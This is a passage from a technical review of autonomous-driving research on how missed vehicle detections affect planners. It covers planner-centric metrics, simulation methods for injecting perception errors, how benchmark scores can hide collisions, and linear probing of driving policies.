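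DGSP can also work with planners that the theorem does not cover, such as PDM-Closed, a published rule-based planner that generates and scores candidate trajectories. The researchers ran this planner repeatedly with and without hypothetical objects, and did not use its internal formulas. On 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, another collection of recorded driving, the planner's trajectory with DGSP stayed within half a metre of the reference trajectory in 97.2% of scenes, compared with 91.2% for the draft. DGSP saved less here, using two thirds of the reference's pixels. With a planner that reacts only to time to collision, DGSP matched the reference on 89.9% of Argoverse-HD frames, while the 512-pixel image matched it on 96.3%. The system needs successive views of each object to estimate closing speed, and cropped areas give it fewer of them.

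The field has to come from the planner that will act on the detections. Using the braking planner's field and support for a planner that chooses among 15 trajectories lowered agreement from 97.8% to 96.5%. A car beside the ego vehicle's path may be irrelevant to a planner that can only brake but decisive for one about to steer around an obstacle.

Pham and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator on 155 Bench2Drive routes that required braking, with three runs of each. The braking planner controlled the brakes, while a separate program steered along the route without regard to traffic. DGSP missed an average of 0.28 required braking episodes per run, compared with 0.33 for the reference and 0.44 for the draft. Unnecessary hard braking began 3.07 times per run with DGSP and 3.97 times with the reference.

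Preventable collisions occurred in 2 of the 465 runs with DGSP, 5 with the reference, 7 with the draft and 8 with the 512-pixel image. These counts exclude side and rear impacts, as well as collisions in which the need to brake arose too late. They are too small to establish that DGSP is safer than the reference, and the difference in missed episodes between the two was not statistically significant either. The clearest closed-loop benefit was less unnecessary braking.

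DGSP does not change the weights of the detector or the planner. It can repair a miss if the vehicle is visible to the camera and the detector can recognise it at higher resolution, but it cannot make the planner respond to a vehicle it ignores. It also needs a planner that accepts a list of objects. End-to-end policies often have no such list, so a comparable test requires editing their internal vectors.

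### Scoring misses after the fact

The idea of judging a detector by its effect on planning is older than DGSP. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner to predict where a car will be at each of the next few moments, given the objects around it. They ran the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and measured how far apart the two predictions were. The result is the Planning KL-divergence (PKL):

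$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\leq t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\leq t}))\right)$$

Here $A$ is the detector, $s$ the sensor data, $o^*$ the true objects, and $p_\theta$ the planner's probabilities for the ego vehicle's position $x$. $D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the sum runs over future times up to $T$. In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), a perfect detector scores 0, and the predictions extend up to four seconds ahead.

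Suppose that when the planner is given the true objects, it assigns 80% probability to a position that implies slowing down and 20% to one that implies keeping its speed. If the car ahead is missing from the list of objects, the probabilities become 10% and 90%. The divergence at that moment is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. Missing a car on a side street might leave both probabilities unchanged, so the divergence would be zero.

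PKL can change sharply even when average detection accuracy barely changes. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL on nuScenes with mean average precision, a standard accuracy score. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.49 when the ego vehicle was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. The paper also identified a weakness in the planner used to calculate PKL, which does not receive a route and so may not be able to determine whether the car should turn left or right at a junction.

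Unlike the sensitivity field, PKL requires the true objects, so it can score a detector only on labelled recordings. It also combines the effects of misses and false positives in one number, and it can penalise a change in the predicted path that doesn't make the path worse. Li and Yang (2023) found that PKL could also overlook serious errors, so in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* they proposed a metric based on the planner's costs. In one of their examples, detection errors made the braking far more abrupt, changing the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed, but this had little effect on the PKL score.

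PKL also transfers poorly to other planners. Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ranked 3,376 nuScenes frames by how much a higher-resolution detector improved PKL, then used that detector on the top 20%. This gave a simple braking planner 24% of the best possible improvement, compared with 12% for frames chosen at random. When they measured improvement by how closely the output of PKL's own planner matched its output given the true objects, the figure was 87%.

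*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) evaluates perception errors without using a planner. Its Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking the ego vehicle would have needed at any moment while the detector was missing an object. Separate metrics measure the speed lost to false positives and the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision by steering.

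If the missed vehicle holds a steady speed, the braking needed at each moment is $(\Delta v)^2 / (2(R - 0.3\Delta v))$, where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and 0.3 seconds the assumed reaction time. The missed car at 20 metres requires 2.9 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 without the reaction time. MDR also accounts for the other vehicle's acceleration. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and the missed car is travelling at 5 and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the requirement rises to 4.1. This is just above the threshold of 4.0 at which Kaul and colleagues classify a miss as critical.

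In tests of three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds, depending on the system, the type of error and the dataset. Even a long miss can require little braking. One detector missed a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared.

MDR can overstate the danger of a miss. Before scoring an error, it checks whether the two vehicles could physically collide, but this check ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that MDR rated critical never came within 1.75 metres of the ego vehicle's path, and they were typically more than 20 metres to the side. The matching rule adds further errors, because a car detected 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed even though a planner might still avoid it. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend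 using MDR to find cases to examine, not to certify a system as safe.

But leaving the planner out of MDR helps when the planner is at fault. For the stopped Honda in San Antonio, MDR would have reached its cap of 10 metres per second squared, regardless of what Ford designed the cruise control to ignore. If a miss has a high MDR but lies outside the sensitivity field, it is worth investigating, because either MDR overstates the danger or the planner fails to respond when it should.

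### Two detectors, one planner

A decision can change for the worse even when detection improves. Pham and Ho give two examples from nuScenes in which a higher-resolution detector recovers a bus that a cheaper one missed. In one, the planner slows down as it should. In the other, the system misjudges the bus's position and the planner brakes hard for a bus that is not in its path. To capture this difference, they define the decision value of the better detector as

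$$V = L(\pi(z^c), s) - L(\pi(z^f), s)$$

where $z^c$ and $z^f$ are the object lists from the cheap and the better detector, $s$ is the true scene, and the loss $L$ measures how bad an action is in that scene. $V$ is positive if the better detector improves the decision and negative if it makes the decision worse.

The researchers tested PDM-Closed on 1,440 moments from 60 nuPlan scenarios. Both detectors were the same YOLOv8s network, run at 320 pixels to save compute and at 640 pixels for better detection. For each moment, the researchers took the true list of objects and removed the vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles that the detector had missed in the front-camera image. They kept objects outside the image on the list and added the detector's false positives as stationary objects. The safety loss penalised collisions and gaps of less than a metre over the next four seconds.

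The choice of detector changed the safety loss in 45 of the 1,440 states, or about 3%. The loss was worse with the better detector in 20 of those 45. When false positives were excluded and the detectors could err only by missing real objects, the loss changed in only 6 states. With IDM, a simple car-following rule, it changed in only 5 states, even with false positives included.

For PDM-Closed, false positives contributed to most of the differences between the two detectors. Missed vehicles may still matter, because both detectors missed most objects. On average, about 18.5 true objects fell inside the image, of which the weaker detector found 5.4 and the better one 7.7. Any object that both missed was absent from both lists, so it could not contribute to the 45 states or the 6. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most likely to matter, both detectors had a recall of 0.65, so each missed about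 a third of the closest objects. We can learn little from the comparison about the harm these misses caused.

Misses and false positives are also hard to separate. If a detector draws a box too far from a real car, the matching rule counts the car as missed and the box as a false positive. When the researchers removed the false positives, they also removed the planner's only sign of that car. A false positive can also hide the effect of a miss, by making the planner brake for a nonexistent object when it should be braking for the missed car.

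The balance differs with other planners and data. Pham and Ho tested a simple braking planner on 85 nuScenes scenes, giving it the true positions of correctly detected objects. Using a better detector changed the braking loss in 141 frames. It helped in 91 of them, and in 62% of those 91 it had detected a previously missed object that the planner needed to brake for. In the frames where it made the loss worse, it had usually added a false positive.

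The nuPlan test was also open-loop. The planner started afresh at each moment, so the test could not show what happens when a detector misses the same car for several seconds and the gap keeps shrinking. In 70 of Pham and Ho's closed-loop simulations, the choice of detector changed the safety loss over eight seconds. The single-moment result correctly predicted whether the better detector would help or harm in 57% of these (95% confidence interval 41% to 73%), so it may be no better than chance. Measuring the effect of misses directly would require removing chosen vehicles from an otherwise accurate list and letting the simulation continue, as tests with injected detection errors do.

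## Measuring missed-vehicle failures in simulation

Researchers can study missed vehicles in simulation by hiding a vehicle from the policy but leaving it on the road, deleting it from the simulated world, adding errors drawn from a statistical model of a detector, or running a real detector on simulated camera images. These methods test different things. For example, a policy can crash into a hidden vehicle but not into a deleted one.

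| Experiment | What changes | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The policy's input loses the vehicle, but the road keeps it | Whether losing this information causes a collision | How often a real detector would lose the vehicle |
| Deletion | The input and the road both lose the vehicle | Whether the policy drives differently without it | Whether missing it is dangerous |
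| Sampled errors | A statistical model removes, moves or adds objects in the input | How a planner copes with errors of a given kind and frequency | Whether a real detector makes the same errors |
| Real detector | The simulator renders images, and the perception system processes them | Whether this system misses the vehicle and then crashes | Whether it would do the same with real images |

### Hiding a vehicle that stays on the road

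In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway and temporarily removed the lead vehicle from the detector's output. With normal perception, none of the 120 runs ended in a collision. When the lead vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs did.

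These collisions happened after the lead vehicle reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 18 metres in that time, though the gap shrinks by less if the lead vehicle is also moving. The minimum time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

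Both controllers in this study follow fixed rules rather than learned ones. One brakes hard when the time to collision drops below 1.2 seconds, and the other is an adaptive cruise control that keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. A learned policy could do better or worse. If it has a memory of recent frames, it might keep braking for a car that has just vanished. The tracker was also simple, linking detections by distance and overlap. A system that fills in short gaps in detection, as Autoware's interpolator does, might have avoided some of these crashes.

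*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded Waymo traffic, hidden behind other traffic until a chosen time before it would hit the ego vehicle. The paper calls this time the reaction window and measures it against a reference car that follows the IDM car-following rule, so it does not depend on the policy under test. Each policy drives under two conditions. In the masked condition, it receives no information about road users that are out of sight. In the unoccluded condition, it receives this information as if the obstacles were transparent. The hazard is on the road in both conditions, so a difference in collisions shows how much the earlier information helps.

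Some hidden hazards leave no time to react, so a crash does not always mean the policy drove badly. Ma and colleagues therefore search a library of 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for a safe one. They label a test Reactive if a safe manoeuvre exists after the hazard comes into view, and Anticipatory if they find one only when the hazard is visible earlier.

In the 31 Anticipatory tests with vehicles, a basic IDM planner collided every time in the masked condition but only 3.7% of the time in the unoccluded one, so nearly all of its collisions came from missing information. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that scores candidate paths, collided 69.4% of the time in the masked condition and 44.7% in the unoccluded one, so missing information explains only some of its collisions.

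LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided in 90.3% of these tests in both conditions. Ma and colleagues explain this by the planner's limited input. It receives only objects within an area of 80 by 20 metres, so a vehicle approaching from the side can be visible but outside that area. Researchers therefore need to check that a vehicle was in the policy's input before concluding that the policy ignored it.

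Even when a planner crashes only because its view is blocked, it may still have had time to react. Of 515 tests with PDM-Closed, 56 ended in a collision that did not happen when the planner could see through obstacles. In 35 of those 56, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the hazard came into view.

Ma and colleagues also trained LatentDriver further on an equal mix of the safe manoeuvres and ordinary driving logs, and compared it with a copy trained on logs alone. On 484 Reactive tests that neither copy had trained on, the collision rate was 23.7% with the manoeuvres and 78.4% without them. Adding the manoeuvres therefore lowered the rate by about 55 points compared with logs alone, and by about 50 points compared with the original model, which had collided in 73.3% of the tests.

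Part of this gain came from slower driving. With the hazard removed, the model trained on the manoeuvres covered 58.4 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71.1 for the logs-only copy and 103.1 for the original. In the roughly 115 tests where it travelled at least as far as the logs-only copy, its collision rate was still 35.1 percentage points lower. It hit other road users in 4.6% of tests, compared with 0.4% for the logs-only copy and 17.5% for the original. The training changed the policy's weights, so the result does not show whether a repair to a frozen policy could achieve the same gain.

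### Deleting a vehicle from the world

Deleting vehicles from a scenario makes it easier to drive, which can hide how the deletion affects the policy. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built 800 CARLA scenarios from recordings by cameras mounted above 15 intersections in Beijing, which capture vehicles that a car's own cameras cannot see. To measure how much these hidden vehicles matter, they deleted those that did not appear in the ego vehicle's cameras when it drove the original route. They then repeated the test with all hidden road users deleted, including pedestrians and cyclists. The table shows the driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

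| Policy | Nothing deleted | Hidden vehicles deleted | All hidden road users deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 29.01 | 29.87 | 29.57 |
| TCP | 48.47 | 47.53 | 46.66 |
| VAD | 62.29 | 64.17 | 65.89 |
| UniAD | 77.62 | 76.80 | 78.49 |

AD-MLP is a useful control because it relies on the ego vehicle's own past motion and receives no information about other road users. Deleting them therefore removes nothing from its input, so its gain of up to 0.86 points must come from an easier road or from chance. UniAD's scores change by about the same amount, in both directions. VAD's gain of 3.6 points is larger, but the results give one score per case with no range, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is noise.

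Yu and colleagues conclude that leaving out hidden road users makes the test easier. This is plausible, partly because the other vehicles in the simulation follow their recorded paths and never react. If a policy enters the intersection later than the original driver did, a car that would have braked in reality can hit the policy's vehicle. Deleting that car also removes this artificial collision.

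Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that removing other vehicles from a scene can make a policy drive worse. Their policies drive in GPUDrive, a fast simulator that supplies vehicle positions directly, without a detector. The researchers removed vehicles at random from 10,000 recorded scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data. It is unclear how many kinds of policy these results cover, because the text refers to two models and the figure caption to one.

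Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policies depend spuriously on traffic, probably because most of the training scenes contain several vehicles. A policy might, for example, stay on the road partly by following the car ahead. However, an empty road is also an unfamiliar input, and networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs even if they never relied on other cars. A researcher could separate these explanations by moving the other vehicles far away instead of deleting them. The input would still contain traffic, but the policy would have no nearby car to follow.

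The two studies reached different results because they deleted different vehicles. Yu and colleagues deleted vehicles that the cameras could not see, which made the road easier but barely changed the policy's input. Jeon and colleagues also deleted vehicles that were in the policies' input, and the change in input seems to have outweighed the benefit of an easier road. Neither test measures the danger of missing a vehicle. Jeon and colleagues' probes, covered in the next section, come closer to measuring this because they show when a policy begins to represent a vehicle it is about to hit.

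### Perception error models

A perception error model replaces the sensors and the detector with a program that adds realistic mistakes to the true list of objects. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx S\&P(W) = W + E$$

where $W$ is the true list, $S\&P$ the real sensing and perception system, and $E$ its errors. The simulator does not have to render any images, which makes the method cheap, and the researcher can vary one kind of error at a time.

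The simplest error model drops each vehicle with a fixed probability in every frame, independently of the previous frame. Real misses tend to last longer than they would under this model because their causes persist across frames. For example, a car hidden behind a truck in one frame is usually still hidden a tenth of a second later.

A two-state Markov chain can represent this. A vehicle is either detected or missed, and the probability of each state depends on the state in the previous frame. If $a$ is the probability that a detected vehicle becomes missed, and $b$ the probability that a missed vehicle is detected again, then

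$$\text{share of frames missed} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{1}{b} \text{ frames}$$

Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a car in 25% of frames. If the misses are independent, the average gap is 1.3 frames, and the probability of missing the car in five given consecutive frames is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. Now suppose a missed car is detected in the next frame with probability $b = 0.1$, and a detected car is missed in the next frame with probability $a = 1/30$. The detector still misses 25% of frames, but the average gap is a full second, and the probability of missing the same five frames is $0.25 \times 0.9^4$, or about 16%. Recall is 75% in both cases, but the second detector is about 170 times as likely to miss the car for that half second.

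In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how gaps in detection affect collisions. They had Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, follow a simulated vehicle to a red light. They varied the share of time the simulation reported the vehicle to Apollo and the average length of the gaps. Raising this share reduced collisions only until it reached about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when the vehicle was rarely reported, as long as each gap was short.

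Losing an object's track can be dangerous even when detection has no gaps. In a test where a pedestrian stepped into the road, Apollo received a detection of the pedestrian in every frame, but the error model sometimes broke the link to earlier detections. Apollo could then treat the pedestrian as a new object, which made the pedestrian's speed hard to estimate. As the probability of losing track approached 50%, Apollo could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. A lead vehicle is already in the ego vehicle's path, so its position alone is a reason to slow down. For a pedestrian about to cross or a car about to cut in, the planner also needs its direction and speed.

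The same experiments show why a test needs a run with perfect perception. When a pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even when it received the pedestrian's true position, because its planner could not handle the scene. Adding position errors therefore made little difference.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, analyse persistent misses mathematically, for linear controllers rather than learned policies. Their model switches at random between states, such as "detected" and "missed". The average squared error in the ego vehicle's motion stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices $P_i$, one for each state, that satisfy

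$$A_i^T P_i + P_i A_i + \sum_j q_{ij} P_j < 0$$

for every state $i$. Here $A_i$ describes how the error evolves in that state with the controller running, and $q_{ij}$ is the rate of switching from state $i$ to state $j$.

The condition is easier to understand with a single error, such as the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead. Suppose this error grows at rate $g$ while the car is missed, and the detector finds the car again at rate $q$. For the missed state, the condition becomes $2gP_m + q(P_d - P_m) < 0$, where $P_m$ and $P_d$ are positive numbers for the missed and detected states. This is possible only if $q > 2g$, so the average length of a miss, $1/q$, must be shorter than $1/(2g)$. If the error grows at a rate of 0.5 per second, misses must last less than one second on average, however rare they are. Otherwise, a few very long misses dominate the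 average squared error. Because the condition only limits an average, a particular run can still end in a collision when the condition is met.

Researchers can also fit an error model to a real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility, and fitted a separate Markov chain to each combination. Where a zone had few examples, they used neighbouring zones to improve the estimate.

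They then ran each scenario 500 times per sensor setup. When the ego vehicle followed a car at 7 metres per second, it came within a metre of the car in 61.6% of runs with the error model for a single front camera. It never came that close with the models for lidar alone or for camera, lidar and radar combined. When a pedestrian crossed, the ego vehicle came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, even though that model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. The researchers traced the difference to large errors in the pedestrian's position, which a count of false negatives would not have revealed.

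An error model is valid only if the car behaves the same way with the model as with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues say checking this properly requires physical tests. A weaker check is to compare the size and distribution of the errors. Their model's timing is also limited by the nuScenes labels, which are half a second apart and so contain little information about shorter gaps. Ganiuly and colleagues found collisions once gaps exceeded 0.4 seconds.

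### Searching for plausible errors that cause a crash

Random sampling can take a long time to produce a dangerous error. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, search for dangerous errors directly. They first train a network to imitate a particular detector. Given the true objects and a map, it generates the boxes that the detector might report, including misses, misplaced boxes and false positives. A set of adjustable numbers, called latent variables, determines which errors appear. The search then works as follows:

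1. Set the latent variables to their most likely values and generate the boxes.
2. Give the boxes to the planner and measure how close its planned path comes to any real object.
3. Adjust the latent variables to bring the path closer to an object, with a penalty for unlikely values and a fixed limit on how far each may move.
4. Stop when the path hits a real object, or after 100 adjustments.

The researchers repeat this up to five times per scene, each time aiming at a different object. The network processes the whole scene at once because a detector's errors on neighbouring objects are often related. It can make similar errors on a group of parked cars, for example. A simpler model, which drops objects at a fixed rate and adds random noise to the rest, imitated the detectors less well. On a measure of how far a model's precision differed from that of DETR3D, one of the detectors, the simpler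 model scored 0.082 and the network scored 0.038 (lower is better).

Hanselmann and colleagues tested an imitation-learned planner with each of three camera-based detectors. With actual output from one of them, BEVFormer, the planned path hit an object in 3.20% of scenes, compared with 3.36% with the network's most likely imitation of that output. The search raised the rate to 4.47% when each latent variable could move by one standard deviation, and to 6.20% with three standard deviations. The paper's headline figure of 85% is the relative increase from 3.36% to 6.20%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. The errors that caused these collisions were generally no larger than DETR3D's ordinary errors, so the planner is vulnerable even to errors of ordinary size.

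The 6.20% is the share of scenes in which the search found a harmful error within the limits, not an estimate of how often a real car would crash. Such errors could be rare in practice. The limits apply to each latent variable separately, so a combination of many slightly unusual values could still be very unlikely. The figure also covers every kind of error, including some that made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic. It is unclear how many of the extra collisions involved a missed vehicle.

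The test is also open-loop, so the planner cannot recover when a better detection arrives. Hanselmann and colleagues' network generates errors for one moment at a time, so it cannot show what happens when a miss persists.

### Running real perception on simulated images

In the other three experiments, the researcher either decides what the policy misses or chooses the model that determines it. If the simulator renders camera images, the policy can miss vehicles without the researcher arranging it. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) uses a neural network to reconstruct a real street in 3D from about 20 seconds of driving. The simulator renders the images that the ego vehicle's cameras would capture, the policy plans a path, and a vehicle model moves the ego vehicle along that path. The simulator then renders new images from the new position.

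Ljungbergh and colleagues place one vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. This other vehicle is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming in that lane, or crossing from the side. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. The researchers built the scenarios from 14 nuScenes recordings and ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

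UniAD and VAD, another camera-based planner, both failed badly in these tests. Ljungbergh and colleagues say the planners failed despite accurately perceiving their surroundings. The researchers could check this because both planners output object detections as well as a path. If they are right, the planners mispredicted, ignored, or responded too weakly to many of the vehicles they hit. To classify a particular collision, a researcher would still need to check when the planner detected the vehicle it hit. Xiong and colleagues used the same simulator to test their collision predictor, which a later section covers.

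A detector might also miss a car because the simulator rendered it badly. Ljungbergh and colleagues compared the planners' perception on real and rendered images and judged the difference small enough for the test to be useful. They inserted only vehicles that the original recording captured from close enough and from the right angles. They left out pedestrians because the renderer can only handle rigid objects.

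NeuroNCAP also removes all other moving vehicles from the scene. This could account for some of the crashes, since Jeon and colleagues' result suggests that some policies drive worse when there is little traffic. Running each scenario without the inserted vehicle would show whether the planner drives normally on that road.

Pham and colleagues' braking test in CARLA, described in the previous section, also ran a real detector on rendered images, but its planner was rule-based and took a list of objects as input.

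### What the simulators include

The choice of simulator limits which of these experiments a researcher can run.

| Simulator | What the policy receives | Other traffic | Suitable experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Camera, lidar and radar data from a graphics engine, or true positions | Scripted vehicles, or recorded paths in DriveE2E | All four |
| GPUDrive | True positions and a map | Vehicles from Waymo recordings | Hiding, deletion, sampled errors |
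| nuPlan | True positions and a map in its standard planning tests | Recorded or reactive vehicles | Hiding, deletion, sampled errors |
| NeuroNCAP | Realistic camera images reconstructed from nuScenes | One vehicle on a collision course, plus stationary vehicles | Mainly the real detector |

According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), even the strongest recent planners on nuPlan rely on true object positions. nuPlan scores therefore don't measure how well a planner copes with missed vehicles. The paper also describes HUGSIM, which, like NeuroNCAP, renders realistic images from reconstructed drives.

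The results also depend on how other vehicles behave. *nuPlan-R* (2025) introduced traffic designed to react more realistically and tested planners in it and in the original nuPlan simulation. Rule-based planners scored lower in the new traffic, and learned planners scored higher. The behaviour of other vehicles can also change what happens when a policy misses one of them. A vehicle that follows a recording never brakes for the ego vehicle, so the simulation may exaggerate the harm of a miss. A reactive vehicle may swerve or stop, preventing the collision that the ego vehicle's error would have caused.

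Another limitation of simulators built from a car's own recordings is that they leave out any vehicle the recording car never saw. DriveE2E avoids much of this problem by using cameras above the road, and OnCue avoids it by inserting hazards. When Ma and colleagues searched 33,648 logs, replaying the recorded road users gave only three suitable conflicts with the reference car, while inserting vehicles gave 13,572 valid tests.

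### How scores can hide a missed vehicle

The collision rate is the share of runs in which the ego vehicle hits something. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the vehicle covers. GPUDrive has a similar measure, goal progress, which is $1 - d_{\text{final}}/d_{\text{initial}}$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. A car that never moves hits nothing, so a low collision rate is informative only alongside a measure of progress.

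In the standard formula, CARLA's driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A policy that finishes the route but hits one vehicle it missed therefore scores 60, the same as a policy that safely and permanently stops 60% of the way along. Averaging across routes makes these collisions even less visible. If a policy completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes but hits a vehicle on 11 of them, with no other infractions, its average score is still 98.

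Success rate is stricter than driving score because in Bench2Drive it counts only routes that the policy finishes in time and without infractions. In DriveE2E, UniAD had a driving score of 77.62 but a success rate of 47%.

NeuroNCAP uses a scale from 0 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4 \max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the ego vehicle had done nothing. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports an average of 2.38 for its driving model in the frontal scenarios, the best result at the time. A policy could get this score by avoiding 48% of the collisions and hitting the other vehicle at full speed in the rest, or by crashing every time after cutting the impact speed by about 60%. The collision rate is needed to distinguish the first case, in which the policy may be missing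 the vehicle entirely about half the time, from the second, in which it responds in every run.

Time to collision can reveal near misses that the collision rate leaves out. But it is infinite when the ego vehicle follows another car at the same speed, even if the gap is only three metres. It also has to be calculated from true positions, because the policy's own data gives no time to collision for a vehicle it missed. According to Kaul and colleagues, it also does not distinguish the consequences of missed vehicles from those of false positives.

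A planner's open-loop score can improve while its driving becomes less safe. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner further to improve its score on predicted paths. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but the collision rate in closed-loop tests also rose, from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covers the whole planned path, while the car follows only the first part before planning again. A small speed error at the start of each plan barely affects the score, but its effect builds up because the car repeats the error with each new plan.

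Even a closed-loop collision rate may not reveal that a policy never responded to a vehicle or cyclist. Ma and colleagues tested the same encounters with reaction windows of one, two and three seconds. For PDM-Closed, collisions with cyclists fell from 59.1% with the shortest window to 5.5% with the longest, as one would expect. LatentDriver, however, collided more often when it had more time. In 29 encounters, it avoided the cyclist when given one second to react but hit the cyclist when given three.

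In the one-second versions of those 29 encounters, LatentDriver was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the three-second versions, its median peak braking was zero, so in at least half of them it hit the cyclist without braking. The versions differed in the cyclist's speed as well as the length of the window. But a test that used only the one-second window would have counted all 29 encounters as successes.

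## Reading what a policy encodes about nearby vehicles

When a policy hits a vehicle without braking, the collision alone does not show whether the policy had encoded that vehicle's motion. Researchers can look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen fact from a frozen network's internal vectors. Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to test how well driving policies encode where other vehicles are about to go. Their policies receive the states of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so the study covers failures to anticipate a vehicle's motion, not failures to detect the vehicle.

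### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take measurements without changing the model. To train one, a researcher runs the frozen network on many examples, stores the vector $h$ that one layer produces for each, and labels each example with the correct answer. The probe computes

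$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to raise the probability of the correct label. The researcher then scores the probe on new examples.

Suppose the probe predicts which of 64 squares of road a car will occupy in one second, and the car's token contains 128 numbers. $W$ then has 64 rows of 128 weights, one row per square, and $b$ has 64 constants, so the probe has 8,256 adjustable numbers in total. It can only weight the token's numbers and add them up, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already put the information into a form that is easy to use.

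A probe can score high even if the network learned nothing, because the policy's input already describes the other car, and the path of a car at steady speed is easy to extrapolate. The researcher trains a second probe on the raw input and subtracts its score from the first probe's. If the raw-input probe scores 3% and the probe on the internal vectors scores 9%, the gain is 6 percentage points.

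This gain comes from making information about the road easier to read. The network computes its vectors from the input, so they cannot contain new information. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

Part of a gain can also come from the network's structure rather than its training. When Alain and Bengio passed images of handwritten digits through random, untrained layers, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2%. An untrained copy of the same network is therefore a useful second baseline. Jeon and colleagues report a raw-input baseline but not an untrained-network baseline.

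### Three models and a grid

Jeon and colleagues probed three models. The first learned by behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded driver's action at each moment, and the second by reinforcement learning. The third, SMART, is a published model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. It has no ego vehicle, so the researchers treated one vehicle as the ego and probed for the vehicle nearest to it.

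The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. About 90,000 remained after the researchers excluded those with traffic lights or overpasses. They trained the behaviour-cloning policy on 100 to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning policy on 100 to 10,000.

The "true" vehicle positions in these recordings are estimates. According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Waymo's software computed them after the drive, refining each vehicle's box with data from every frame in which the vehicle appeared. A car cannot do this while driving because it doesn't have the later frames. The simulator, GPUDrive, can imitate lidar, but the policies here received lists of vehicle states. In *GPUDrive* (2024), Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues call the simulator's option to show a policy everything within a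 fixed radius "somewhat unphysical" and intend it mainly for debugging and quick tests.

Jeon and colleagues list each surrounding vehicle's speed, size, collision state and relative goal coordinates as inputs to the policies, but not its position. GPUDrive supplies relative positions, so the goal coordinates may be mislabelled positions. If the policies did receive other vehicles' goals, they had a strong hint about where each vehicle was heading, which would make weak predictions more surprising.

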